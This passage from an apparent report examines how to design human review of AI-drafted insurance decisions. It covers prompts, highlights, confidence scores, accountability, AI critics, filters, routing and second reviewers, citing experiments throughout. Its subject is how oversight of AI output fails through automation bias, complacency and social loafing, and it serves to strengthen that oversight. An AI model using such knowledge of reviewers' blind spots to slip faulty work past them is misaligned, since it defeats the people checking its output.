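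Interviews with 12 other people suggest how a prompt might work in cases where it helps. Some participants had gone straight to the draft and barely looked at the plan or the source material. The prompts made them examine steps they had skipped, and they often went back to the source while answering. Others found the what-if question intrusive, and one said it "interrupted my thought process".

A forcing question can also fail because it is too general, as most of the unsuccessful checks were in the experiment with silent programming faults. A claims reviewer who hasn't opened the policy record can speculate about what would happen if a step failed, but can't say which deductible applied on the date of the damage. Many products don't ask specific questions. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) notes that commercial AI services typically return suggested revisions as a list with a single question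 about accepting them. The equivalent in claims would be one "Approve" button for coverage, payout and wording together.

### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlighting saves the reviewer some searching by marking the passages most likely to be wrong. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes an early field experiment in which business researchers at the consulting firm Accenture used a tool that highlighted possible errors and omissions to review text from a language model. Accuracy rose, and the reviews did not take significantly longer. Those language models are long out of date, but people's reactions to highlights have probably changed less.

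A highlighting tool may lead people to assume that unmarked text has already been checked. Skitka's students made a similar mistake in the flight simulator when their aid failed to announce an event. Highlighting can therefore lower the share of faults people catch overall, even if every highlight is useful.

Suppose the insurance office's reviewer catches 60% of faults without highlights. With highlights, the reviewer catches 90% of marked faults but only 30% of unmarked ones.

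| Share of faults the tool marks | Marked faults caught | Unmarked faults caught | Total caught, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 36 of 40 | 3 of 10 | 39 |
| 50% | 22.5 of 25 | 7.5 of 25 | 30 |
| 30% | 13.5 of 15 | 10.5 of 35 | 24 |
| No highlighting | – | – | 30 |

With these numbers, the tool has to mark more than half of the faults to be worth having. It may mark the kinds of fault that software recognises but miss many omissions and breaches of unstated requirements, which reviewers most need help finding. The office can test the tool by planting some faults that it marks and some that it doesn't, then comparing reviewers' catch rates for both with their rate on drafts without highlights.

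A later experiment, listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), tested highlights and disclaimers on wrong AI advice about estimation problems and questions from the American law school admission test. The paper classes it as a study of how much people relied on the advice, not whether they verified it. This limits its use for designing a review, because people may rely less on wrong advice either because they check it better or because they distrust all the advice.

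### Explanations and stated confidence

An explanation is most likely to help when the reviewer can check it against something. If a draft refuses an insurance claim because a plumber's report describes a leak lasting several months, the reviewer can open the report. A fluent paragraph about gradual damage that cites nothing only gives the reviewer more text from the same system, possibly with the same fault.

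In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations made people more confident in one task without making them more accurate. On law school admission questions, however, people recovered best from the AI's errors when they had explanations from a language model. One plausible reason is that those questions contain the whole argument, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text.

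*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for judging whether an AI's answer was correct: the full source document, passages retrieved from it, and an explanation by a language model. People with the explanation trusted the AI most and accepted its answers most often. People with the full document reported the heaviest workload. The retrieved passages look like the best compromise, since people who had them trusted the AI no more than those with the full document and reported no more work than those with the explanation. But a reviewer can't tell from the passages what the retrieval missed, so somebody still needs to read the whole file where omissions matter.

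A stated confidence can guide how closely reviewers check a whole draft, as a highlight does for a single passage. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which showing a model's confidence helped people match their trust to its reliability. Cues about the likely accuracy of ChatGPT's advice also helped the doctors in the follow-up trial. But reviewers may put in less effort when the stated confidence is high, as Agarwal and colleagues found. This is sensible if high-confidence drafts contain few faults, but otherwise harmful.

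Before showing the stated confidence to anyone, the insurance office can sort a few hundred carefully checked drafts by that number and count the faults in each group. If drafts marked 95% are wrong nearly as often as drafts marked 70%, the office should hide the number. It should run this check separately for each type of claim.

Reviewers who are more confident in their own answer are less likely to switch to the AI's, whether the AI is right or wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports an exploratory analysis of 206 cases in which 27 people had given a different answer from the AI. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale lowered their odds of switching by about 42%, after adjusting for whether they and the AI were right.

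### Effort and reward

The largest of these experiments concerned what happens when a reviewer finds something wrong. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports of their greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had in fact written the figures themselves, imitating errors that language models make on this task. Each screen showed a table from a report and a figure, and asked whether the figure was correct. Everyone saw ten tables. The researchers varied three things at random:

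- whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong
- whether people who flagged a figure also had to enter the correct value
- whether the most accurate 10% of people would receive a bonus of £0.75

They measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

In *Bias in the Loop*, requiring people to enter the correct value for each figure they flagged made them flag fewer figures. They missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, although the difference disappeared in the adjusted analysis. People seem to have needed stronger evidence before flagging a figure, probably because flagging took more work. The abstract of the version published in 2026 mentions the missed errors but not the fewer false alarms, so it makes the requirement look worse than it was.

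This is still a bad trade for the insurance office, because a missed fault in an injury claim does far more harm than a false alarm, while overall accuracy counts them equally. Beck and colleagues suggest that one group could judge the figures and another could correct those the first group flags. In a milder version, the reviewer clicks on the faulty passage and leaves the correction to a colleague. The office could also make approving a draft take a little work, such as typing in the deductible from the policy record, so that approval is no longer the easiest option.

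The bonus had no meaningful effect, but it was small. One person in ten received it, so it was worth 7.5 pence per person on average, about 4% of the £1.95 that everyone earned for the task. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of larger bonuses, or of paying reviewers for each planted fault they catch.

The AI's early reliability made no difference either. This seems to contradict the research on complacency, but the ten tables took people only about nine minutes, and complacency took about 20 minutes to appear in the 1993 flight simulation. Beck and colleagues also found only that a good or bad start made little difference over the next seven tables. They didn't test whether months of sound drafts make people careless.

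How well people caught errors depended more on what they had to know than on anything the researchers varied, so better screens will not help much if reviewers don't understand the rules they are applying. Participants caught 82% of errors that resembled typing mistakes and 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding what counts as a valid figure, even though the rules for this were at the bottom of every screen. One correct figure depended on a technical distinction between ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of people judged it correctly.

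About 44% of the participants had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Of these, the more sceptical caught more errors and were more accurate overall, despite raising more false alarms. An office would have trouble using such a survey to choose reviewers, because applicants would soon work out which answers get them the job.

### Making reviewers answerable

In principle, people who expect to justify a decision look harder for reasons it might be wrong. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) tested this in six online experiments on service work with 1,370 participants, including 160 retail employees. In one experiment, participants checked four AI-written posts for a clothing shop, two of which were wrong. One wrong post listed the shop as open all day, every day. Some participants read that they had to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions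 to a manager, while others read that a basic check would do and no manager would look at their work.

Kunz and Le found that people who said they felt less accountable had higher complacency scores, and that people with higher scores accepted more wrong output. But the researchers didn't assign how accountable people felt, and careful people may both feel more accountable and check more, whatever their instructions. In the three experiments that analysed decisions to accept or reject output, feeling less accountable had no significant direct effect on accepting wrong output. Kunz and Le's summary for managers concludes that the absence of accountability is the primary driver of complacency, which is a stronger claim than their data support.

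Even if the proposed chain of causes is right, the instructions probably had little effect in some of the experiments. In the clothing shop experiment, they changed how accountable people felt by only 0.44 points on a seven-point scale. The reported coefficients imply that the laxer instructions would raise a 40% chance of accepting the post with the wrong opening hours to about 42%. In an experiment with a car dealership's advertising, the instructions changed how accountable people felt by 2.8 points, and the same calculation gives a rise from 40% to about 47%.

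An older study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers found a similar gap between what people are told and what they feel. Pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits flew simulated scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some pilots accountable had no significant effect on performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable for how they dealt with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. This was also a correlation, found after the fact. Pilots may have been hard to influence because they already work under strict rules and have an obvious interest in landing safely. A claims reviewer who has never had to explain an approval might respond more to being made accountable.

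Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A tick box confirming that the reviewer checked the policy record is therefore poor evidence that they did, even if everyone ticks it honestly. The office would learn more by asking the reviewer to enter the figure from the record.

How reviewers expect to be judged may also affect whether they catch faults. In Le and Kunz's last experiment, an AI-written letter rejected a warranty claim by blaming the customer's power supply, although the diagnostic report pointed to a possible defect in the television. Higher complacency went with a greater tendency to follow the wrong letter among participants who expected to be judged on following procedure, but not among those who expected to be judged on the result. Le and Kunz suggest that people who are judged on procedure may tick off the steps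 and assume that the letter must be right.

Judging reviewers by results is difficult in an insurance office, though, because most decisions turn out well even if the reviewer does nothing. It is fairer to judge them by how they do on planted faults. Another of Le and Kunz's experiments suggests that the reviewer's workload also needs attention, because the link between low felt accountability and complacency was strongest when participants had a complicated procedure to follow and other urgent tasks waiting.

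### A review screen for the insurance office

The office could build the following screen and routine, starting with injury claims.

1. **The claim file opens before the draft.** The AI summaries that Wang and colleagues tested had less influence on people who had already read the source.
2. **The reviewer enters a provisional decision and payout, or "can't tell", before seeing the draft.** Fogliato's participants agreed less with wrong advice when they answered first. Because they also agreed less with right advice, a mismatch sends the reviewer back to the file and does not count as a flag.
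3. **The screen asks one question that could expose a likely fault in this type of claim.** For water damage, it might ask when the leak began. Ghosh and colleagues' general what-if question did not help people catch faults.
4. **Each figure and reason in the draft links to the passage it came from.** In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, retrieved passages kept the workload down without raising trust as much as an explanation did. The reviewer still reads the whole injury file, since links can't reveal an omission.
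5. **Highlights and confidence scores stay off until the office has tested them.** The test compares catch rates for marked and unmarked faults with the rate on drafts without highlights, because Skitka's students missed so many of the events that their aid did not announce.
6. **To flag a draft, the reviewer clicks on the faulty passage, and a colleague corrects it.** Beck and colleagues' participants missed more errors when they had to supply the correct value.
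7. **To approve a draft, the reviewer enters the deductible and policy dates from the record.** The pilots' false memories are a reason to ask for the figures and not for a tick.
8. **Once a week, a supervisor asks each reviewer to explain a few approvals from the file, and goes through any planted faults they missed.** Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect of imposed accountability, so the office should keep these meetings only if catch rates improve.
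9. **Windscreen claims skip the provisional decision.** The extra minute would cost 67 cents per claim, and most of these drafts don't justify a review at all.

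## Using a second AI to help check

A better screen still leaves one person to find every fault. The insurance office could also run a second AI system over the drafts, separate from the one that writes them, and use it in any of three ways:

- An *adviser* gives the reviewer an opinion or a list of possible faults, and the reviewer still decides on every draft.
- A *filter* picks out suspicious drafts for the reviewer, who never sees the rest.
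- *Routing* is a rule that sends each case either to a person or to an AI, which then decides it alone.

Bad advice from a second AI can lead a reviewer to abandon a correct judgement. If the AI instead filters what the reviewer sees, a poor filter hides faults that the reviewer might have caught.

### Where people and AI make different mistakes

A second opinion is useful only if it is sometimes right where the first one is wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how often this happens when people and AI judge the same questions. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 questions. Many of the questions resemble checking an AI's work, such as judging whether a household robot should refuse an instruction or whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive. A committee of three people answered each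 question separately, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, answered the same questions.

Committees working without AI help were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%, but often on different questions.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
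| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Shi and colleagues call the 12.7% the *opportunity*, the share of questions on which a human answer would correct an AI error. The 15.5% is the *risk*, the share on which a human answer would replace a correct AI answer with a wrong one. A perfect selector, which picks a right answer whenever either side has one, would score

AI accuracy + opportunity = 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

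Its gain over the better of the two sides is the smaller of the opportunity and the risk. Combining two judges who fail on exactly the same questions therefore gains nothing.

An office is unlikely to find a 12.7-point opportunity in its own work. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that were hard for AI, and dropped some realistic ones because the AI they tried already got them right about 96% of the time.

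The study also suggests that a person adds more to an AI than another AI does. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors (0 would mean unrelated errors). On seven of the eight sets of questions, the committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although they were less accurate overall than either model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models, which found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were more alike, so the two best models on the market may be less independent than they seem.

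### An AI that advises the reviewer

Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of AI help. In one, Sonnet offered three possible answers with a short reason for each, in random order and without showing which it ranked highest. In the other, Gemini split the question into parts, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Neither changed overall accuracy much. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's list and 64.5% with Gemini's parts.

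The committees' accuracy on questions the AI got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's list, and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's parts. This drop doesn't show in the overall average because people also agreed with the AI more often when it was right.

| Questions | Share of all questions | Change in the committees' accuracy with Sonnet's list | Effect on the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
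| Sonnet wrong | 34.7% | −16.1 points | −5.6 points |
| Sonnet right | 65.3% | +7.3 points | +4.8 points |
| All | 100% | | −0.8 points |

With the help, the opportunity shrank from 12.7% of questions to about 7%, but a manager who compared only the overall scores would conclude that the help had made almost no difference. With Gemini's parts, the committees corrected fewer errors, but the overall score still rose by two points because the gain where the AI was right was larger (11.5 points).

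One question shows how this can happen. A user had asked whether music could also have bad effects on hormones, and raters had to say which of two replies the user preferred. The replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking about a film the user had watched. The user had preferred that one, and all three unaided raters chose it. The AI's notes called the question about the film out of place or irrelevant, and all six raters who saw them chose the other reply. (The raters could not see the earlier conversation, so the AI's objection looked reasonable.)

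Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on its list was right, people choosing from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. Gemini was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on questions about cultural knowledge it filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

Shi and colleagues caution that this was not a randomised comparison. They collected each condition in a separate study and cannot show from their records that participants were assigned at random. The AI helpers also had no web search, while the standalone models had it for two sets of questions, so some of the help was probably worse than the AI answers in the comparison. The team also had to correct two mistakes in its data. Unaided committees had at first looked better on one set because they had about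 seven voters instead of three, and worse on another because the software had discarded a quarter of their answers over formatting. An office that compares reviewers with and without AI could easily make similar mistakes.

### Tutors who overruled the AI

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar pattern when the same people worked with and without AI. In the study, 47 trained tutors and 48 other people judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Everyone did five rounds of 20 judgements in varying order, one without AI and four with GPT-4's verdict, sometimes with explanations or highlights. The researchers arranged for the AI to be right 80% of the time.

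Over all five rounds, the tutors averaged 71.2% and the others 74.7%. Those averages include the round without AI, so separating it from the other four is clearer.

| | Tutors without AI | Tutors with AI | Others without AI | Others with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong where the AI was right | 25% | 18% | 22% | 11% |
| Wrong where the AI was wrong | 52% | 70% | 54% | 80% |
| Overall accuracy | 69.6% | 71.6% | 71.4% | 75.5% |

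Chen and colleagues conclude that experienced tutors lost accuracy by overriding correct advice more often, but these tutors also overrode wrong advice more often. If we count each override as a flag, the tutors caught 30% of the AI's faults with 18% false alarms, and the others caught 20% with 11% false alarms. Both pairs of rates give a d' of about 0.4, so the two groups were equally poor at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The tutors had a lower threshold for overriding the AI. They raised about three extra false alarms for each extra fault they caught, which reduces accuracy but is worthwhile if a missed fault does more than three times as much harm as a false alarm.

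The result is also weak evidence about experienced experts, because the tutors' average age was 22 and, without AI, they did no better at the task than the other group. It therefore doesn't show that novices make better reviewers. The more worrying finding for an office is that neither group reached the 80% that the AI would have scored alone.

### Critics that list possible faults

An AI critic gives the reviewer specific objections to check rather than a verdict to accept or reject. If it flags that a letter uses last year's deductible, the reviewer can check the policy record. An early example was CriticGPT, a 2024 OpenAI model that pointed out bugs in code. Shi and colleagues write that it improved people's performance, but that people working with the critic did no better than the critic alone.

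Much of the recent evidence comes from scientific peer review. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) describes a large randomised study at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, in which AI feedback led reviewers to revise their reports. It also summarises *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for which 45 scientists judged individual criticisms of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. The AI reviewers raised issues that the human reviewers had missed, but they overlapped heavily with one another and exaggerated minor points. The hard part is therefore shifting from producing criticisms to deciding which are justified.

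That part can take a lot of work, because a critic may object to everything. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), all five models found something to criticise whenever the researchers asked them to review a claim. One of the researchers checked 100 of these reviews by hand; 44 identified the actual flaw and 56 raised some other concern. With such a critic, the reviewer can't conclude from an objection alone that a draft is faulty, and must check each objection against the file. The insurance office should therefore test a critic on sound drafts as well as faulty ones and count its unfounded objections.

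AI critics miss faults too. Two older models tested in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) caught only a small fraction of 145 errors that researchers had inserted into papers. Adding a one-sentence instruction to verify the content roughly doubled the number they caught, so an office should try better instructions before it pays for a better model.

Song tested whether the critic should be a different model from the author. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude together caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by a different model caught 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one.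 A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone did no better than Claude. The experiment was small, and Song had to exclude one batch of reviews because its origin was uncertain.

Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors. A reviewer who reads a long list of objections may also stop looking for others. In a small feasibility study, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) found that a detailed AI critique covered many issues but also influenced which ones human supervisors paid attention to. Highlighting carries the same risk of steering reviewers' attention.

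The faults a critic can find also depend on what it is given to read. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes how the organisers of the AAAI-26 conference had a second model look for problems in AI-written reviews without giving it the papers. Such a critic can notice a rude remark or a contradiction within the review, but it can't tell whether the review misstates the paper. Likewise, in the insurance office, a critic that reads only the letter can't tell that the letter gives last year's deductible.

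### A filter in front of the reviewer

When reviewers can't read everything, a filter can direct them to where faults are more likely. *ACT as Human* (2025) tested this on AI-generated image labels. An AI critic picked out labels that looked wrong, and people then checked those. In a collection of about 50,000 images, having a filter mattered far more than using a different model for it. Checking labels at random would have sent people 4,866 that were already correct. This fell to 2,805 when GPT-4o criticised its own labels, and to 2,692 with the best critic from another model.

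Using a second AI as a filter helps less when the first AI makes few mistakes. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) used a second model to re-examine passages that a first model had assigned to categories. In two categories, only 12% and 8% of the assignments were wrong, so the second model had little to remove. It also checked only passages that the first model had put in a category, so it could not recover any that the first had overlooked.

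Suppose the insurance office's filter flags 70% of faulty drafts and 10% of sound ones. It then sends reviewers 130 of the day's 1,000 drafts, 35 of them faulty. At six minutes a draft, reviewing these takes 13 hours, compared with 100 hours for all 1,000. But if reviewers still catch 60% of the faults they see, they catch 21 a day instead of 30. To catch 30 again, they would have to find 86% of the faults that reach them.

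They might manage it. More than a quarter of the drafts they see are faulty, so the low-prevalence effect should be weaker. They could also spend 20 minutes on each draft and still save more than half the time. The other 15 faults go out in the 870 drafts that nobody has read. Those 15 probably include the faults that are hardest for an AI to detect, especially if the filter runs on the same model that wrote the drafts.

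### Sending each case to a person or an AI

AI advice can make people's decisions worse where they know more than the AI, and people can spoil decisions that the AI would have got right. One response is to have people and the AI work separately. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), in which 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays of past patients. At different times they saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The researchers scored their assessments against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

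The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their estimates closer to the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate. Their accuracy improved when the AI's predictions were confident and fell when they were uncertain. Access to clinical history, which the AI lacked, did improve the radiologists' accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the harm to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own. They also treated it as independent evidence, although both opinions came largely from the same image. If a faint shadow looks like fluid to both the radiologist and the AI, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate tests.

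The researchers then worked out who should read which cases. When the AI was confident that a patient did not have the condition, it did better alone than a radiologist who could see its prediction, but when it was unsure, radiologists did better without it. The best arrangement therefore sent most cases to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and rarely used a radiologist with AI help. Agarwal and colleagues kept this conclusion in the latest version of the paper, released in August 2026. However, the AI was an image classifier from 2019. A current model could also read the clinical history, which would presumably remove some of the radiologists' advantage.

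Agarwal, Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky later tested routing on fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked online participants to judge whether statements were true, with or without GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People who always saw the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | about 73.3% |
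| AI decided the confident cases, people decided the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decided the confident cases, people decided the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

Routing worked best, which supports the advice from radiology. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain cases made no significant difference, whereas it had harmed the radiologists' performance. Where a person had to decide every case, as the law sometimes requires, the estimate clearly helped. People still did worse than the AI on cases where the AI was confident, because they trusted their own judgement too much. Of the statements they called definitely true, 16% were false.

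The benefit of routing may not last. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The best routing rule would still send some statements to people, though far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. Claims work may differ if reviewers know things the AI can't look up, such as what a claimant said on the phone.

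Shi and colleagues had less success with routing. They tried 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and pairing of human and AI. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the human or the AI alone, whichever scored higher. The rules relied largely on confidence, and the AI was often confidently wrong. On the unsafe robot tasks, for example, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five in 39 cases that the committee got right, so the rule never used the committee's answer. One rule chose Gemini's answer every time.

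The two results are compatible. Agarwal and colleagues had about 42,000 labelled statements of a single kind, so they could work out how often the AI was right at each level of confidence. Shi and colleagues fitted each rule to a mixture of very different tasks, and also applied it to two sets of questions that had not been used to fit it. An insurance office is closer to the fact-checking case if it fits a separate rule for each type of claim, using drafts that somebody has carefully checked.

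### When a second AI is worth adding

The evidence supports using a second AI as a checker when its errors differ from those of the first, when reviewers form their own judgement before seeing its advice, and when someone checks a sample of what it filters out.

The office can test whether the second AI's errors differ from the reviewers' by running it on planted faults that reviewers have already missed. Its overall catch rate is a poor guide, because an AI that catches 60% of faults adds nothing if reviewers catch the same ones. Reviewers miss eight faults a day in injury claims. If the second AI found a quarter of them, it would catch two more faults a day, which could prevent $6,000 of harm. If it also flagged 10% of the 80 sound injury drafts, the false alarms would take a colleague about 40 minutes to check.

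Giving the second AI different information may do more to keep it from repeating the first one's errors than choosing a different brand of model. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, Alex Moehring suggested training AI systems to focus on information that people are not already using. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) supports this idea with a proof that a person working with the best AI to hand cases to can get far better results than one working with the AI that is most accurate alone. The insurance office, for example, might use a simple system that only compares repair invoices with past claims, which no reviewer has time to do.

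The case for giving advice late is more indirect. Shi and colleagues propose asking for the human's judgement first, but did not test this. They also cite an experiment in which people relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. The office could therefore wait until the reviewer has entered a provisional decision, then show the second AI's objections, each with a link to the supporting passage in the file. Because the software records the provisional and final decisions, the office can count how often the objections turn a wrong decision into a right one and how often they do the reverse. The office should stop showing the objections if they do more harm than good on drafts with planted faults and drafts already checked and found sound.

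The office can monitor the filter the same way it monitors unreviewed windscreen claims, by checking a random 30 of the 870 unread drafts each day. This takes five of the 87 hours that the filter saves, and would find about ten faults in a month of 20 working days. The type of fault matters as much as the number. If most are overlooked exclusions, the office should send every claim that involves an exclusion to a reviewer, whatever the filter's result.

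## Adding a second person

The office could also give each draft to a second human reviewer. Organisations did this long before AI. Two nurses work out the same drug dose, two airport screeners look at the same bag, and in much of Europe two specialists read each breast X-ray. The benefit depends on how often both reviewers miss the same fault and how carefully each checks when someone else is also checking.

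### What two reviewers should catch

The office's reviewer misses 40% of faults. If a second, equally good reviewer misses faults independently of the first, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of them, so together they catch 84%. But their misses may be correlated. For two reviewers who each miss a share m of the faults,

share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where r is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one reviewer's misses tell us nothing about the other's, and 1 if they miss exactly the same faults. (Shi and colleagues measured 0.41 between people's errors and an AI's, so 0.5 is not far-fetched for two people with the same training.)

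| Situation | Each reviewer catches | Correlation of misses | Together they catch | Faults caught, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60% | 0 | 84% | 42 |
| Correlated misses | 60% | 0.5 | 72% | 36 |
| Each eases off | 45% | 0 | 70% | 35 |
| Each eases off a lot | 37% | 0 | 60% | 30 |
| Each eases off, with correlated misses | 45% | 0.5 | 57% | 29 |

In the fourth row, the office pays two people to do what one careful person did alone, and in the last row the two people do slightly less than that.

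Two reviewers who never speak to each other can still tend to miss the same faults, because some faults are harder to catch than others. The reviewer in the earlier example caught 90% of wrong policy numbers and 30% of overlooked exclusions, or 60% of an equal mix. Two such reviewers together catch 99% of the wrong numbers but only 51% of the exclusions, or 75% of the mix. They would catch 84% if each had a 60% chance of catching every fault.

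The office would do better with a second reviewer who is good at what the first one is bad at. Someone who catches 70% of overlooked exclusions and 50% of wrong numbers also averages 60%, but together the two reviewers would catch 87% of the faults.

### Crews in the flight simulator

After finding that an automated aid made students miss events on their own instruments, Skitka and colleagues tested whether a partner would help. Of the 144 students they recruited, 48 flew the simulator alone and 96 flew in two-person crews. Over four flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong advice six times. In each crew, one student steered and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch the instruments while doing two-digit multiplications, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

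On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed the wrong advice 3.25 times out of six. Crews did not differ significantly from students flying alone on either measure. If two students had each missed events at that rate independently, a crew would have missed only about 0.6 of the six.

Skitka gives only combined averages for crews and individuals, so crews may still have had a modest advantage. Nobody recorded where the students looked, so we can't tell whether they relied on each other or missed the same things independently. The multiplications may also have caused some of the errors, since competing tasks made people miss failures in the earlier complacency experiments.

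The same experiment compared three kinds of training. One group of students learned that they could check the aid's advice against the instruments, and a second learned that they must. A third also learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. The third group followed the wrong advice 2.59 times, compared with 3.31 for those who had to check and 3.84 for those who were told they could. The extra training therefore helped students resist bad advice, though they still followed it more than two times in five. None of the training significantly reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid didn't mention them. The journal version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), gives the same result. Showing the word "Verify" beside every recommendation had no effect on either kind of error.

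### Easing off

*Social loafing* is people's tendency to make less effort on a shared task than they would alone. In the classic experiments, people pulled less hard on a rope or clapped more quietly when others were doing it too. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) looked for social loafing in people monitoring an automated process, and found that those who shared the job checked the process less often than those who did it alone.

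That leaves open whether the pair still does better than one person alone. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey studied this in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016) with 36 people in a simulated control room. Each participant did two tasks by hand and also decided, 144 times in 48 minutes, whether to check an automated system's diagnosis against the raw data. Half believed that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same system and that only the team's result would count.

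People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, and people with a partner checked 85. Together, two partners covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. Two people checking independently at the solo rate would have covered about 137. Solo checkers checked slightly more as the session went on and paired checkers slightly less, so most of the pairs' early lead in coverage disappeared. The system never made a mistake in this experiment, so the experiment measured how often people checked, not how many faults they caught.

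A follow-up, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), did include failures. People who shared the task and expected to hear only their team's result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and again the pair together did no better than one person. When pairs expected individual feedback, each member checked about as much as someone working alone, and the pair found more failures than one person. This is the most practical result in this group of experiments, because an office can give individual feedback without hiring anybody.

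People who ease off when a second person is added may ease off further as more join. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Scott Sagan, who studied guards at nuclear sites, in which a second or third person still helps but larger crews become less reliable than a single operator. The insurance office would see the same pattern if each extra reviewer lowered everyone's catch rate by 15 percentage points. Two reviewers would together catch 70% of faults, three 66% and four 48%.

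### Checking after somebody else

Office reviewers usually work one after the other. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs with a similar arrangement. The second checker spent less time on a document and missed more errors when a highly reliable colleague had already checked it, but did not reduce their effort when the first checker was less reliable.

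In Cymek's own experiments, people searched simulated mammograms made of grey noise for the letter E and ignored similar-looking Fs. One image in ten contained an E. In the first experiment, 60 people worked alone or as the first or second member of a supposed team. Team members could not see each other's marks, and their computers weren't really connected, so Cymek combined their results afterwards. Team members did not reduce their effort. People working alone found 40% of the Es and teams found 71%, though teams also made nearly twice as many false alarms.

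Independent searchers with the partners' separate rates would be expected to find about 73% between them, so the partners' misses were hardly correlated. That is probably because anyone who looks straight at an E recognises it, which makes a miss mostly bad luck. But a reviewer who doesn't know an exclusion will miss it every time.

In the second experiment, second checkers saw marks that had supposedly come from a first checker. The marks were perfect for 240 images and absent for the last 80. Second checkers spent 7.0 seconds on an image, compared with 8.9 for first checkers and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between first and second checkers was significant. In the last 80 images, second checkers found 34% of the Es, about the same as people working alone (36%), and made hardly any false alarms. Seeing a colleague's marks seems to have made them quicker and more reluctant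 to add their own, but not clearly worse at finding targets.

The harm was greater when people had other work to do. Cymek summarises two experiments from 2022 in which people did quality control alongside two other tasks. Second checkers who saw a reliable partner's results checked far less and found fewer defects, while those who could not see the results kept up their effort.

An AI system can also be the first checker, as when an AI critic lists objections before the reviewer starts. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot arm had supposedly inspected the boards and marked the defects. The robot missed five defects, all in the last quarter of the session. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of these five on average, while students working alone found 4.2. Both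 groups spent the same time and looked at the same share of each board, so a log of reviewing time would not have revealed the problem.

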